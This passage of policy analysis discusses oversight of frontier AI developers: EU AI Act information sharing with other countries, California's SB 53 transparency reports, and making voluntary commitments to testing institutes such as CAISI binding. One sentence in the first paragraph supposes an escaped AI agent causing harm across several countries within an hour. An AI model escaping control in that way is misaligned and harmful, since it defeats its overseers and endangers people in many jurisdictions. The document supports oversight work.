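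Arnold and Llerena see the same opportunity abroad. The EU AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, so the US government could learn of incidents that no American law requires a company to report. Scott Singer and his coauthors note in the Carnegie study of SB 53 that many governments will want a report when a model causes serious harm within their borders. An escaped agent can do harm in several countries within an hour, so sharing reports is more useful than it would be for most industrial accidents.

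Developers could make their voluntary commitments to testing institutes binding under state law without any new legislation. SB 53 already requires a large developer to follow what its framework says about outside assessment. If Anthropic's framework promised CAISI 30 days with each new frontier model, withholding a model would violate California law, even though the federal agreement would remain voluntary. A company that wants to keep its discretion will write "may", as OpenAI does, instead of making a promise.

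SB 53 already makes one part of voluntary testing visible by requiring large developers to describe the role of outside evaluators in their transparency reports. If a developer stopped involving an institute in its risk assessments, an official could look for the change by comparing the developer's two latest reports.
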